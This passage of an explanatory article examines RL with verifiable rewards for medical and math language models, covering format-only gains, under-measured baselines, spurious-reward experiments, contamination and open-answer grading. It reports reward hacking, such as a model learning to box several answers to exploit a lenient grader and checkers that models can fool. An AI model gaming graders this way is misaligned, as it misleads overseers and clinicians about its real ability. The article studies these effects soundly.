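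These figures are rough because the open-answer test was not very sensitive. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 49.2% on it, only 6 points above untrained Qwen2.5-7B, compared with a gap of up to 45 points on MedQA with options. GPT-4.1-mini could add clarifying details when it rewrote a question, which may have made some questions easier. Other questions may have several good answers without the options, so that even an excellent model often gives one that doesn't match the key. A 3-point rise on this test covers half the gap between untrained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its small size doesn't show that RLVR taught the model almost nothing.

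The rise at least seems repeatable. The researchers ran five variants of RLVR on multiple-choice questions, changing the prompt, the format reward or the length of training. All five scored between 39.0% and 40.0% with options and between 44.6% and 46.3% on open answers. The untrained model had scored at most 43.35% on open answers.

The variant without a format reward scored 39.56% with options, practically the same as the 39.34% with the reward. A reward for correctness alone still teaches the format, because the model has to put the correct letter where the program will look to earn it.

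### Why did AlphaMed fail on open answers?

AlphaMed-7B also started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Liu and colleagues trained it with RLVR on nearly the same questions. It averaged 40.51% in the format comparison when given answer options, slightly better than the researchers' own model. It scored 9.46% on open-ended answers, far below the untrained model. The reasoning prompt raised that score to 24.46%.

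AlphaMed knows more medicine than its MedQA scores suggest. It scored 69.9% with options and 5.5% without, an E of about 0.41, which on its own could suggest that it had mostly learned to exploit the options. But its rise from 9.46% to 24.46% came from a change of prompt, which can't teach a model medicine, so it must already have had the knowledge. Further training on open questions raised its score to 38.35%. That training could have taught it some medicine, but the untrained model already scored 43%, so most of the gain is probably recovered ability.

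The cause may be that AlphaMed still answers with a letter. Its training rewarded it for putting a letter in the box, and the open-answer prompt also asks for a box. A judge looking for a diagnosis would mark a letter wrong, however good the reasoning is. Reading a few dozen outputs would show whether the model does this.

It is less clear why the researchers' model did not develop the same problem. They point out that AlphaMed trained for roughly twice as many steps and had no separate format reward, but their own variants weaken both explanations:

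| Change to the researchers' RLVR run | Open-answer score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.33 |
| No format reward | 46.24 |
| No format reward and no special prompt | 46.12 |
| Twice as long | 45.07 |

The longer run was about 309 steps, close to AlphaMed's 300, and still scored 45%. No variant combined longer training with the other changes, and the two projects also differed in other settings.

Chance may also have played a part. The model is rewarded only on questions with answer options, so nothing in training prevents its behaviour on questions without them from drifting. Two runs can therefore reach the same score on exam questions but differ greatly on other tasks.

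### Training in other formats

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on open answers and on ranked lists. For each format, they fine-tuned one copy on worked examples from a larger Qwen model and trained others with RLVR. For the untrained and fine-tuned models, the table shows the better of two prompts (average scores in per cent):

| Method | Training format | Options | Open answers | Ranked lists |
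|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 31.24 | 43.35 | 48.58 |
| Fine-tuning | Options | 41.54 | 48.04 | 57.50 |
| Fine-tuning | Open answers | 37.80 | 47.04 | 51.32 |
| Fine-tuning | Ranked lists | 12.62 | 1.80 | 49.10 |
| RLVR | Options | 39.34 | 46.33 | 40.06 |
| RLVR | Open answers | 36.80 | 25.22 | 3.59 |
| RLVR | Ranked lists | 22.40 | 19.01 | 56.61 |

Fine-tuning on worked examples with options did at least as well as RLVR on the same kind of question, in all three formats. Zhang and colleagues had found RLVR about 8 points better on the health section of MMLU-Pro, but they compared it only with a model that learned to answer without reasoning. Here, the fine-tuned model had worked reasoning to imitate, and it scored 61.1% on that section, compared with 58.8% for the RLVR model.

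RLVR on open answers made the model worse at giving them. The reward checked whether the text of the correct answer appeared anywhere in the boxed answer, so the model learned to put several answers in the box, which the judge used in testing rejected. The model scored 3.59% on ranked lists, mostly because only about one output in ten contained a list that could be extracted.

The paper's two versions draw opposite conclusions. The earlier version, the source of these figures, concludes that RLVR carries over to other formats better than fine-tuning does. The current version concludes that fine-tuning is more stable across formats and that RLVR is often brittle, depending heavily on the reward. It also reports that format robustness, meaning how reliably a model stays correct when the requested format changes, ranged from 35% to 100% across the 15 models. The table can support either conclusion.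 Fine-tuning on lists harmed performance in the other two formats more than RLVR on lists did, but with open-answer training, it was RLVR that harmed performance in the other formats. The current conclusion seems fairer for models trained on exam questions, especially given AlphaMed.

Another experiment shows that a model's score on questions with options can change greatly for reasons unrelated to medicine. Under some list rewards, several models wrote lists averaging more than 700 items, possibly because they repeated themselves towards the end and became less likely to stop. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by max(0, 1 − λ(L − 1)), where L is the number of items and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, a list of three items keeps 80% of its reward. The penalty raised a list-trained Qwen model's score on MedQA with options from 17.1% to 65.0%, close to the 66.9%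 achieved by training on options. Both list-trained runs used the same medical questions, and neither showed the model any options in training.

### Under-measured baselines in published claims

The same problem has affected well-known RLVR papers in mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that seven of them reported for models before RL training with the developers' official scores or a standardised re-evaluation. Most of the papers reported baselines that were substantially too low. In several, the model's reported score after training was lower than the original model's score in a proper evaluation.

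Chandak and colleagues list ordinary causes for the low baselines: a prompt in the wrong format, a program that misses some answers, an unsuitable sampling temperature, too low a limit on output length, or no worked examples in the prompt. Fixing these requires no training. They acknowledge that some of their comparisons are between a model that saw examples in its prompt and a trained model that did not. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt.

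*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a post by Chandak and colleagues, gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B a score of 64.3% before reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A paper the post criticizes had reported 49%. One reader commented under the post that 49% was believable because the model's developers had reported only 55.4%. Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH dataset, and that two other papers had measured 64.8% and 63.6% on the 500 problems.

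The reader's other objection, that a better evaluation might also raise the score after training, is harder to answer. The criticised paper reported a gain of 28.8 points with correct rewards, from 49% to about 78%. If the evaluation problems affected only the untrained model, the real gain is about 13.5 points, but if they lowered both models' scores by 15 points, the gain is still 28.8. Settling this requires running both models through the same evaluation, and Chandak and colleagues said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. The reader concluded only that the papers had provided too little evidence for their claims. *Mirage or Method* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since linked such conflicting conclusions to how well a model already suits the task.

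The medical results above include both cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, the evaluation problem mostly affected the untrained model, because training fixed the format. For AlphaMed on open answers, the trained model scored too low.

### When is a format gain worth having?

Hospital software that reads a model's answers automatically can't use answers it can't extract, so raising the extraction rate from 50% to 98% nearly doubles the number of cases it can handle. For this purpose the gain is real, even though the model learned no medicine. But it may not justify expensive training, because a better prompt, a few examples or a program that accepts more layouts might achieve the same thing in an afternoon.

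Learning the answer format barely helps a doctor who reads the model's text herself, because she could already see that the model was recommending nitrofurantoin, whether or not the answer was boxed. If she asks an open question, as doctors usually do, training on boxed letters may make the answers worse.

Presenting a format gain as evidence of medical ability misleads both buyers and researchers. If a developer writes that RLVR "doubled diagnostic accuracy" when it mainly taught the model to put its answer letter in a box, buyers get a false idea of how the model will do on patients, who don't arrive with four answer options. Researchers whose models already box their answers may adopt the training method because of a gain that those models can't show.

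### A fair comparison

A study that wants to separate the two kinds of gain could do the following:

1. Report the extraction rate for every model before and after training, with the reasons for failure. A missing box, two boxes and an output that ran out of room need different remedies.
2. Grade all the outputs a second time with a tolerant grader. This could be a language model that sees the output and the options and reports which option the output chose, or that it chose none. It should not see the key, which might tempt it to give a vague answer the benefit of the doubt. People should check a sample of its decisions.
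3. Find the best prompt for the untrained model on separate questions, trying examples in the prompt, different temperatures and a generous length limit. The trained model should get the same search, since the best prompt may not be the same for both.
4. Train a second copy of the model on the format alone, for instance by rewarding a boxed letter on non-medical questions whether or not it is correct. A medical gain is what the fully trained model achieves beyond this copy.
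5. Repeat the training with several random seeds and give confidence intervals for the differences between models.

The format researchers appear to have run one of their list-trained models twice with the same settings, once in the main experiment and once as the zero-penalty case (λ = 0). The two runs scored 21.9% and 34.6% on open answers, so comparing the methods on a single run each could easily have put them in the wrong order.

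The confidence interval should also reflect that both models answer the same questions. Suppose training changes 15% of the 1,273 MedQA answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, a net gain of 5 points. The margin of error is about 2.7 points when calculated from these changed answers, but about 3.8 if the two scores are treated as independent.

In the example at the start, a tolerant grader might score the untrained model at 57% with its best prompt, the copy trained only on format at 60%, and the fully trained model at 61.5%. The gain from learning medicine would then be 1.5 points instead of 30.8, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance on an exam the size of MedQA.

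## Why can accuracy rise when the reward carries little or no information?

Researchers can measure how much accuracy rises without an extra reward for correct answers by training a copy of the model only on the answer format. For a stricter control, they can assign rewards at random or reward only wrong answers, while keeping the rest of the training the same. If most of the gain remains, rewarding correct answers can't have caused most of it.

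In mathematics, most of the gain did survive for one popular model, and researchers still disagree about why.

### Five rewards for the same model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward. (They call a reward spurious if it has little or no connection to the right answer, which differs from the meaning Guo and colleagues give the word.) The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, and these are the gains:

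| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The same most common answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Any output, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any output with something in a box | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards kept 74% of the gain from training with correct answers. GRPO compares each output with its group, so under random rewards the average advantage of a correct output is zero. This holds even if most of the model's outputs are right, because most of the outputs that get 0 are then right as well. A high share of right outputs therefore doesn't explain the gain. Rad and colleagues' analysis of faulty checkers predicts that a model trained this way will drift without learning.

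Rewarding wrong answers can still raise accuracy. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was largely sound. The reward is also partly a format reward, because an output must contain a readable answer to earn it.

The effect mostly disappeared in other model families. Llama 3 models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, generally stayed flat or got worse with the random, wrong-answer and format rewards. Rewarding correct answers still helped OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little from the weaker rewards (−0.4 to 4.5 points) on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. Rewarding correct answers produced clearly larger gains there.

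Chandak and colleagues report an accuracy of 64.3% for the untrained model. Against that baseline, random rewards raised accuracy by only 6.5 points, and the format reward did not raise it. This comparison assumes that the trained models' reported scores were not also too low.

### Amplifying what the model already does

The first version of *Spurious Rewards* did not settle what caused the gains. The February 2026 revision, also an ICML 2026 paper, attributes them to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a probability of 60% can rise to 72% before the update stops raising it, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Because of clipping, the effects of random rewards don't cancel out exactly. Shao and colleagues argue that the remaining effect favours what the model already tends to write.

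Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python, and because it can't run the code, it makes up the output. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28% of the others. (A table in the paper gives 35% for the others, but only 28% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%. If each style had kept its accuracy, that shift would have added about 10 points, so something else must have improved too. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the gain came from questions on which the model switched from words to code.

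Prompts can produce much of this gain without any training. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards did. Neither the placeholder text nor random rewards contain any information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve the additional problems it got right, by reasoning or from memory.

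Random rewards raise accuracy only if the habit they strengthen is a good one. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92% of its answers, but its accuracy was 39.9% with code and 61.5% without. Nearly all its gains came from dropping code, and random rewards were the only kind that didn't clearly help. This fits the idea that random rewards strengthen common habits whether or not those habits are useful.

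The evidence that clipping explains the gains is weaker. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer raised accuracy reliably, although some runs improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with similar settings and found that runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it could get worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of the tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

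That calculation is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because the rest of the update is noise that averages out. If the correction always pushed in one direction, its total effect would exceed that of noise 17 times its size after about 290 updates. The runs without clipping are better evidence.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's original training text, collected from the web, included benchmark questions with their solutions. Random rewards might then help the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

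Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each question. The table shows how often the model completed the question word for word, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

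Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is hard to explain without contamination.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly ruined the model's ability. They conclude that the earlier gains from random rewards came from memorization.

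The clean test also differs from MATH-500 in the type of problem it contains. Working out a long expression with fractions and powers leaves less choice of method than a word problem, so there may have been no useful habit for training to bring out. Shao and colleagues also report that the model still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which memorised answers can't explain. When they put the same problems into a different story, the model stopped writing code. It may have remembered how to solve familiar-looking questions as well as some of the answers.

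### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right. If n of the G outputs in a group are correct, correct outputs lose this much advantage on average, compared with accurate rewards:

expected loss = n × (G − n) ÷ G

In a group of 16 outputs, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if either 14 or two are correct, so the formula alone doesn't favour strong models over weak ones. It also measures loss relative to accurate rewards and doesn't explain why a model would improve on its starting point.

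Random rewards can also raise accuracy in models other than Qwen. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, then collapsed around step 150 because the run had no clipping to restrain large updates. The model also improved with clipping. Contamination may still play a role, since Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama and its teacher show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains partly to faulty evaluation.

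### Where the dispute stands

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the probabilities that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to the text of MATH-500 while it trained on rewards for wrong answers. The correct answers became more probable, but the questions and answers taken together became less probable. In Llama and OLMo, both became less probable. The researchers then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and the results suggested that the model retrieves memorised answers in layers 18 to 20. Scaling certain neurons in those layers strengthened or weakened the effect.

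This is good evidence that memory plays a part on MATH-500. However, Yan and colleagues classified a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes some of what they wanted to show. On LiveMathBench, which the model had apparently not seen, it made small gains on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute those gains to the answer format and to abilities the model already had.

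In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards produced large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so contamination can't fully explain the gains. They used checkpoints of OLMo-2, which are copies saved at different points in its original training. One came from the end of pretraining, which used mostly web text, and another from shortly afterwards, when the developers had switched to more selective, task-focused text. At the first checkpoint, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by only 4.3. At the second, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points.

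The number of correct outputs can't fully explain the gains either. Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on the same outputs with the same random rewards. When the outputs came from the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the outputs came from the earlier checkpoint, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points, respectively.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to bring out behaviour that training can strengthen, though they acknowledge that the model may only be learning to produce answers it could already give more reliably.

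Random rewards produce inconsistent results even where they raise average accuracy. The average gain of 26.8 points came mainly from four of eight runs. Across 12 checkpoints from the later phase, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Single runs could therefore lead to very different conclusions about OLMo-2, including the flat result in *Spurious Rewards*.

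In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi considered the question open because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The explanations can also all be partly true. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably been trained on much of MATH-500, it had a useful habit that it didn't always use, and a better prompt could raise its starting score. Each of these lets accuracy rise without the reward identifying a single correct answer.

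### Three medical training sets, similar gains

One AlphaMed experiment comes close to testing this, though it wasn't designed to. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on 1,200 questions from each of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. They balanced each set by difficulty, using the number of times the untrained model answered a question correctly in five attempts, and took 200 questions for each score from zero to five.

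All three runs improved on all six medical benchmarks, by as much as 15.5 points on MedQA and 8.8 on MedXpertQA. These are the average accuracies in per cent, with the untrained average calculated from the paper's main results:

| Training questions | After training on 1,200 | Gain (points) | After training on 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | | |
| MedQA | 58.96 | 8.2 | 59.88 |
| MedMCQA | 57.41 | 6.6 | 58.76 |
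| PubMedQA | 55.71 | 4.9 | 55.58 |

PubMedQA's yes/no training questions, which a program labelled from negation cues, can't teach a model much about treating a bladder infection. Yet training on them produced 60% of the gain that training on licensing exam questions did. Part of the gain may come from something the model learned in all three runs, such as putting a letter in the box, finishing its answer, or working through a question in steps. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because each dataset could also have taught the model something different and useful.

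Liu and colleagues argue that MedQA worked best because its questions are the most informative, and they propose question length as a rough measure of informativeness. Doubling the data helped with MedQA and MedMCQA but not with PubMedQA, and adding PubMedQA to the other two lowered the average. The content of the questions evidently matters, since a shared effect would not produce these differences. But three datasets can't establish that informativeness is the reason, because they also differ in subject, number of options and reliability of answers, and MedQA most closely resembles the exams used for testing.

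The reward on PubMedQA started higher than on the other sets, rose quickly and levelled off after about 20 steps, which at 64 questions per step is roughly one pass through the 1,200 questions. The model had seen most of them only once, so it can't have been memorising answers. It must have picked up something general, perhaps the layout or the negation cue. Once the reward levelled off, most groups of outputs were all correct or all wrong and produced no updates, which may be another reason why more PubMedQA questions didn't help.

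*On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different answer formats, reports a similar early jump and attributes it to the format reward. It also found that a higher reward at the end of training did not reliably go with higher final accuracy. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.27), but the runs used different reward rules, so their rewards are not strictly comparable.

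Another AlphaMed result suggests that the gains draw on ability the model already had. Training only on the easiest questions, which the model had answered correctly in all five attempts, was enough to beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on MedXpertQA, the hardest benchmark. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model that learned from GPT-4o's reasoning, scored 16.84%, compared with 13.02% for untrained Llama. Questions that a model already answers correctly can teach it very little medicine. Liu and colleagues note that high scores reached without difficult training questions may not reflect genuine reasoning.

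The difficulty counts also hint at a format problem. They imply that untrained Llama got about 41% of MedQA's training questions right, but it scored 58.7% on the test questions, which come from the same exams. It failed all five attempts on 43% of the training questions, while blind guessing among four options would do so on only 24%. Misleading distractors could explain some of this, but so could answers that the program failed to read. For MedMCQA, the counts imply 54% training accuracy, close to the test score of 56.2%.

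Two facts make AlphaMed's gains more credible. It started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that random and format rewards did not improve in mathematics. MedXpertQA appeared in January 2025, about six months after Llama 3.1, so memorised test questions are a less likely explanation for AlphaMed's gain on it, unless some of those questions were already online.

### The missing medical experiment

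Liu and colleagues include no control with random, format-only or wrong-label rewards in their main text. A search of arXiv in October 2026 found no such control for any model trained on medical multiple-choice questions, though a single search can miss papers.

The experiment would be cheap, since the 1,200-question sets already exist. For the question about the pregnant patient, where the key is E, the rewards would be:

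| Reward | E in a box | B in a box | E without a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Format only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Wrong label (here B) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shuffled key | 1 if the assigned letter is E | 1 if it is B | 0 |

To shuffle the key, the researcher assigns each question a random letter and keeps it throughout training. On average, a correct answer then earns no more reward than a wrong one. A format-only reward stops producing updates once every output contains a boxed answer, but a shuffled key still rewards some boxed letters and not others, so the amount of training is closer to that of a normal run. The run should be short, because a model that sees the same questions many times could memorise the assigned letters.

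Wrong labels would probably do more damage in multiple-choice medical questions than they did in mathematics, where a wrong number can result from mostly sound reasoning. The wrong label in a multiple-choice question is a distractor, and rewarding it trains the model to reject the right treatment. If accuracy rose anyway, the most likely reason would be better formatting.

Suppose average accuracy rises from 50.8% to 59% with the correct answer key and to 55% with a shuffled one. Then about half of the gain doesn't require correct answers, and the correct key added the other 4 points. This split is approximate because the shuffled key may also do some harm by reinforcing wrong answers.

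Gupta and Joshi recommend using random and format rewards as standard baselines, training more than one model family, including benchmarks newer than the model, and checking for contamination. For medicine, that could mean training both Llama and Qwen models, reporting MedXpertQA separately, and giving each model the first 60% of every MedQA test question to see whether it can complete the rest. Each reward would also need several runs because the OLMo-2 results varied so much.

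## Does removing the options solve the problem?

A model can only guess a letter, eliminate weak distractors or follow cues in the options' wording if it is given a list of options. Some developers therefore rewrite exam questions as open questions for training, so that the model has to produce the answer itself. This blocks those shortcuts, but a program can no longer grade the answer by comparing two letters. The grading method that replaces this comparison can make mistakes, and the model can learn to exploit them during training.

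### Converting one question

The question about the pregnant woman with burning urination converts easily. The developer deletes the options, asks which drug she should take, and replaces the letter E in the answer key with "nitrofurantoin". Grading is harder. Here is how two simple programs and a doctor might mark six replies:

| Reply | Exact match with the key | Key appears anywhere | Doctor |
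|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin | Right | Right | Right |
| Macrobid | Wrong | Wrong | Right, a brand of nitrofurantoin |
| Nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Nitrofurantoin, ceftriaxone or ampicillin | Wrong | Right | Hasn't chosen |
| Fosfomycin | Wrong | Wrong | Defensible |
| An antibiotic that is safe in pregnancy | Wrong | Wrong | Too vague |

Exact matching compares spelling, so it rejects "Macrobid" when the key is "nitrofurantoin", the generic name for the same drug. Searching for the key anywhere in the reply accepts a list of three drugs if one of them matches. In the answer-format study, the model trained on open answers learned to put several answers in one box because this kind of grading rewarded it.

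Fosfomycin is a different problem, which more careful handling of synonyms wouldn't fix. The original question didn't list fosfomycin as an option, so nitrofurantoin was the only good answer. Without the options, there are at least two good answers, but the answer key contains only nitrofurantoin.

### Questions that need their options

Some questions make no sense without the list. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes how its researchers screened 4,958 medical questions by asking GPT-5.2 whether each could have a direct answer that stands on its own. Their reasons for dropping a question include the last three in this table (the examples are invented):

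| Type of question | Example | Why it fails without options |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison within the list | Which of the following would most reduce his risk of a stroke? | The best measure of all may not have been on the list |
| False statement | Which statement about nitrofurantoin is false? | Endless false statements would be correct |
| Options that refer to each other | "Both A and C" | There is no A or C |
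| Not a question | "Femoral nerve", followed by four statements | Nothing to answer |

Questions that ask for a comparison between the options were already a problem before anyone applied the method to medicine. *Differentiable Open-Ended Commonsense Reasoning* (2020) describes removing questions of the form "which of the following is the most ..." from general-knowledge datasets and rewording questions with long answers. The correct answer to one was that the Earth's movement around the sun causes a "constellation to appear in one place in spring and another in fall". The reworded question asked what appears in one place in spring and another in fall, which left only "constellation" as the answer.

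Moving part of the answer into the question makes grading easier but changes what the question tests. If the correct answer to a medical question were "give nitrofurantoin and repeat the urine culture after treatment", the edited question would ask which drug to give before repeating the culture. The model would no longer have to know that the culture needs repeating.

### What developers did

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, converted medical exam questions on a large scale because options make it easy to guess correctly without proper reasoning. They started with 192,000 questions from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA, and filtered them like this:

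1. They removed questions that three small models all answered correctly, and short questions.
2. They removed questions that asked for the incorrect option or had several correct answers. GPT-4o then removed any whose answer might be ambiguous or not unique.
3. GPT-4o rewrote the rest as open questions with a short reference answer.

About 40,000 questions remained, or one in five. The rule against short questions must have removed many of the others, because MedMCQA supplied about 95% of the questions and its questions average only 13 tokens. Conversion alone therefore probably didn't cause most of the loss.

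Their printed example shows that the filter doesn't remove all ambiguity about the answer. A 51-year-old man has been breathless and tired for two months, and his heart is enlarged and pumping weakly. The question asks for the most likely cause, and the key is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia", a persistently fast heartbeat that starts above the ventricles. His heart tracing shows an irregularly irregular rhythm without P waves, the textbook description of atrial fibrillation. Atrial fibrillation is a supraventricular tachycardia in the broad sense of the term, so a doctor could reasonably give an answer more specific than the key. She would pick the closest option if there were any, but without options, her score depends on whether the checker accepts the more specific answer.

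Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to check answers because medical terms have too many aliases for exact matching. The model compared each answer with the answer key and returned true or false. A correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong answer received 0.1, and an output that didn't reason before answering received 0.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was first trained on 20,000 worked examples that GPT-4o had helped write, then with PPO on the remaining open-ended questions. Its average accuracy on seven test sets rose from 55.4% to 59.8% after the first stage and 63.9% after the second. On MedQA, its accuracy rose from 58.7% to 69.0% and then 72.6%.

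All seven tests are multiple-choice, so training mainly on open questions evidently didn't prevent the model from improving on that format. But the gain can't be credited to removing the options, because the training data also included 4,000 medical questions that still had them, and the main comparison has no model trained on the same questions with all the options left in. Guo and colleagues did compare better distractors with converting questions to open ones, and found that better distractors raised exam scores slightly more.

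*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports that ByteDance also converted multiple-choice questions for its general reasoning model, turning them into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions to eliminate guessing and better assess reasoning. The training set covered mathematics, physics and chemistry, not medicine, and the report includes no test of the conversion's effect.

Removing the options probably doesn't eliminate shortcut answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that a reward for matching the final answer encourages models to guess an answer and then check it, because this always scores better than giving up and a correct guess earns the same reward as a proper derivation. The paper doesn't claim to have shown that training causes this. In medicine, though, a model could easily come up with candidate answers. For example, doctors commonly use only a handful of antibiotics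 for bladder infections, so a model could write its own list, cross out those that are unsafe in pregnancy and name one of the others. It could also learn to answer "nitrofurantoin" whenever a question mentions burning urination, which would often be right.

### When the checker can be fooled

ByteDance built two checkers to judge whether an answer was equivalent to the reference. The first judged immediately, while the second reasoned first. The first sometimes gave different verdicts on the same pair, such as 2¹⁹ and 524,288. Both agreed with the training labels more than 98% of the time, but on 456 difficult cases labelled by people, the first was right 82.7% of the time and the second 99.3%. The developers chose those cases because the first checker handled them unreliably, so the comparison favours the second.

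*Seed1.5-Thinking* also lists reward hacking as a problem with the first checker and says that the second makes reward hacking harder. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't measure how well a checker resists reward hacking, because a model's answers change during training, and the model will write more of whatever the checker wrongly accepts.

The kind of mistake a checker makes can matter as much as the number of mistakes. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested a checker that accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer to each of 64 questions. It kept the number of errors fixed and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. In one comparison, two repairs removed the same number of errors but led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. A medical checker that accepts "infection" for any infectious disease makes the same error on many questions. If it wrongly accepts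 "fosfomycin" on a single question, a model can't use that mistake anywhere else.

### Rare diseases and vague diagnoses

The rare-disease and vague-diagnosis shortcuts described earlier come from *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a pathology study. In pathology, a doctor examines tissue under a microscope. The study's model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, lists up to ten possible diagnoses and requests tests. After receiving the results, it gives a final diagnosis.

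If any correct diagnosis on the list earned a full point, every extra guess would be free. The researchers instead used:

reward = e^(−i/τ) ÷ (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + ... + e^(−L/τ))

Here i is the position of the correct diagnosis, L is the length of the list, and τ (tau) controls how steeply the reward falls with position. They set τ to 0.8 for the first list. A correct diagnosis in first place then earns:

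| Length of list | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.715 |
| 10 | 0.713 |

The new reward penalizes long lists more than short ones, but extending a list from five diagnoses to ten adds almost no penalty. It also adds almost no reward, since a correct diagnosis in sixth place earns about 0.001. In the experiments, models trained with the all-or-nothing reward listed 9.6 diagnoses on average, close to the limit of ten. With the new reward, using a τ of 0.8 for the first list and 1.5 once test results were available, the average fell to 7.4. These shorter lists included the correct diagnosis slightly more often (64.8% against 62.4%).

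The checker, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, also checks for two faults. Conflict detection catches nonexistent diseases and diagnoses that contradict the facts, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer. The second check, described earlier, would reject a diagnosis such as "soft tissue tumour" because it matches most of the alternatives the patient's doctors had considered. Either fault cancels the reward for the diagnosis and subtracts another 0.3.

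Both checks leave gaps. A rare disease that fits the patient's age and sex doesn't contradict anything, so conflict detection wouldn't catch it. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of the diagnoses doctors had considered.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 386 other cases. These are averages over three model judges, in per cent:

| Model | Correct diagnosis in first list | Correct final diagnosis |
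|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 37.7 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 49.3 | 31.4 |
| 7B model, fine-tuned on worked examples | 49.6 | 30.1 |
| 7B model, trained with the new reward | 64.8 | 38.2 |
| 32B model, fine-tuned on worked examples | 63.6 | 48.9 |

Reinforcement learning clearly beat fine-tuning at the same model size. The tables don't include Qwen2.5-7B before training, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning improved the original model. The researchers also didn't train a version without the two checks or count rare and vague diagnoses before and after training, so the results don't show whether the checks worked. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored low partly because it tended to use its own layout instead of the requested one, so training on open answers evidently doesn't prevent format problems.

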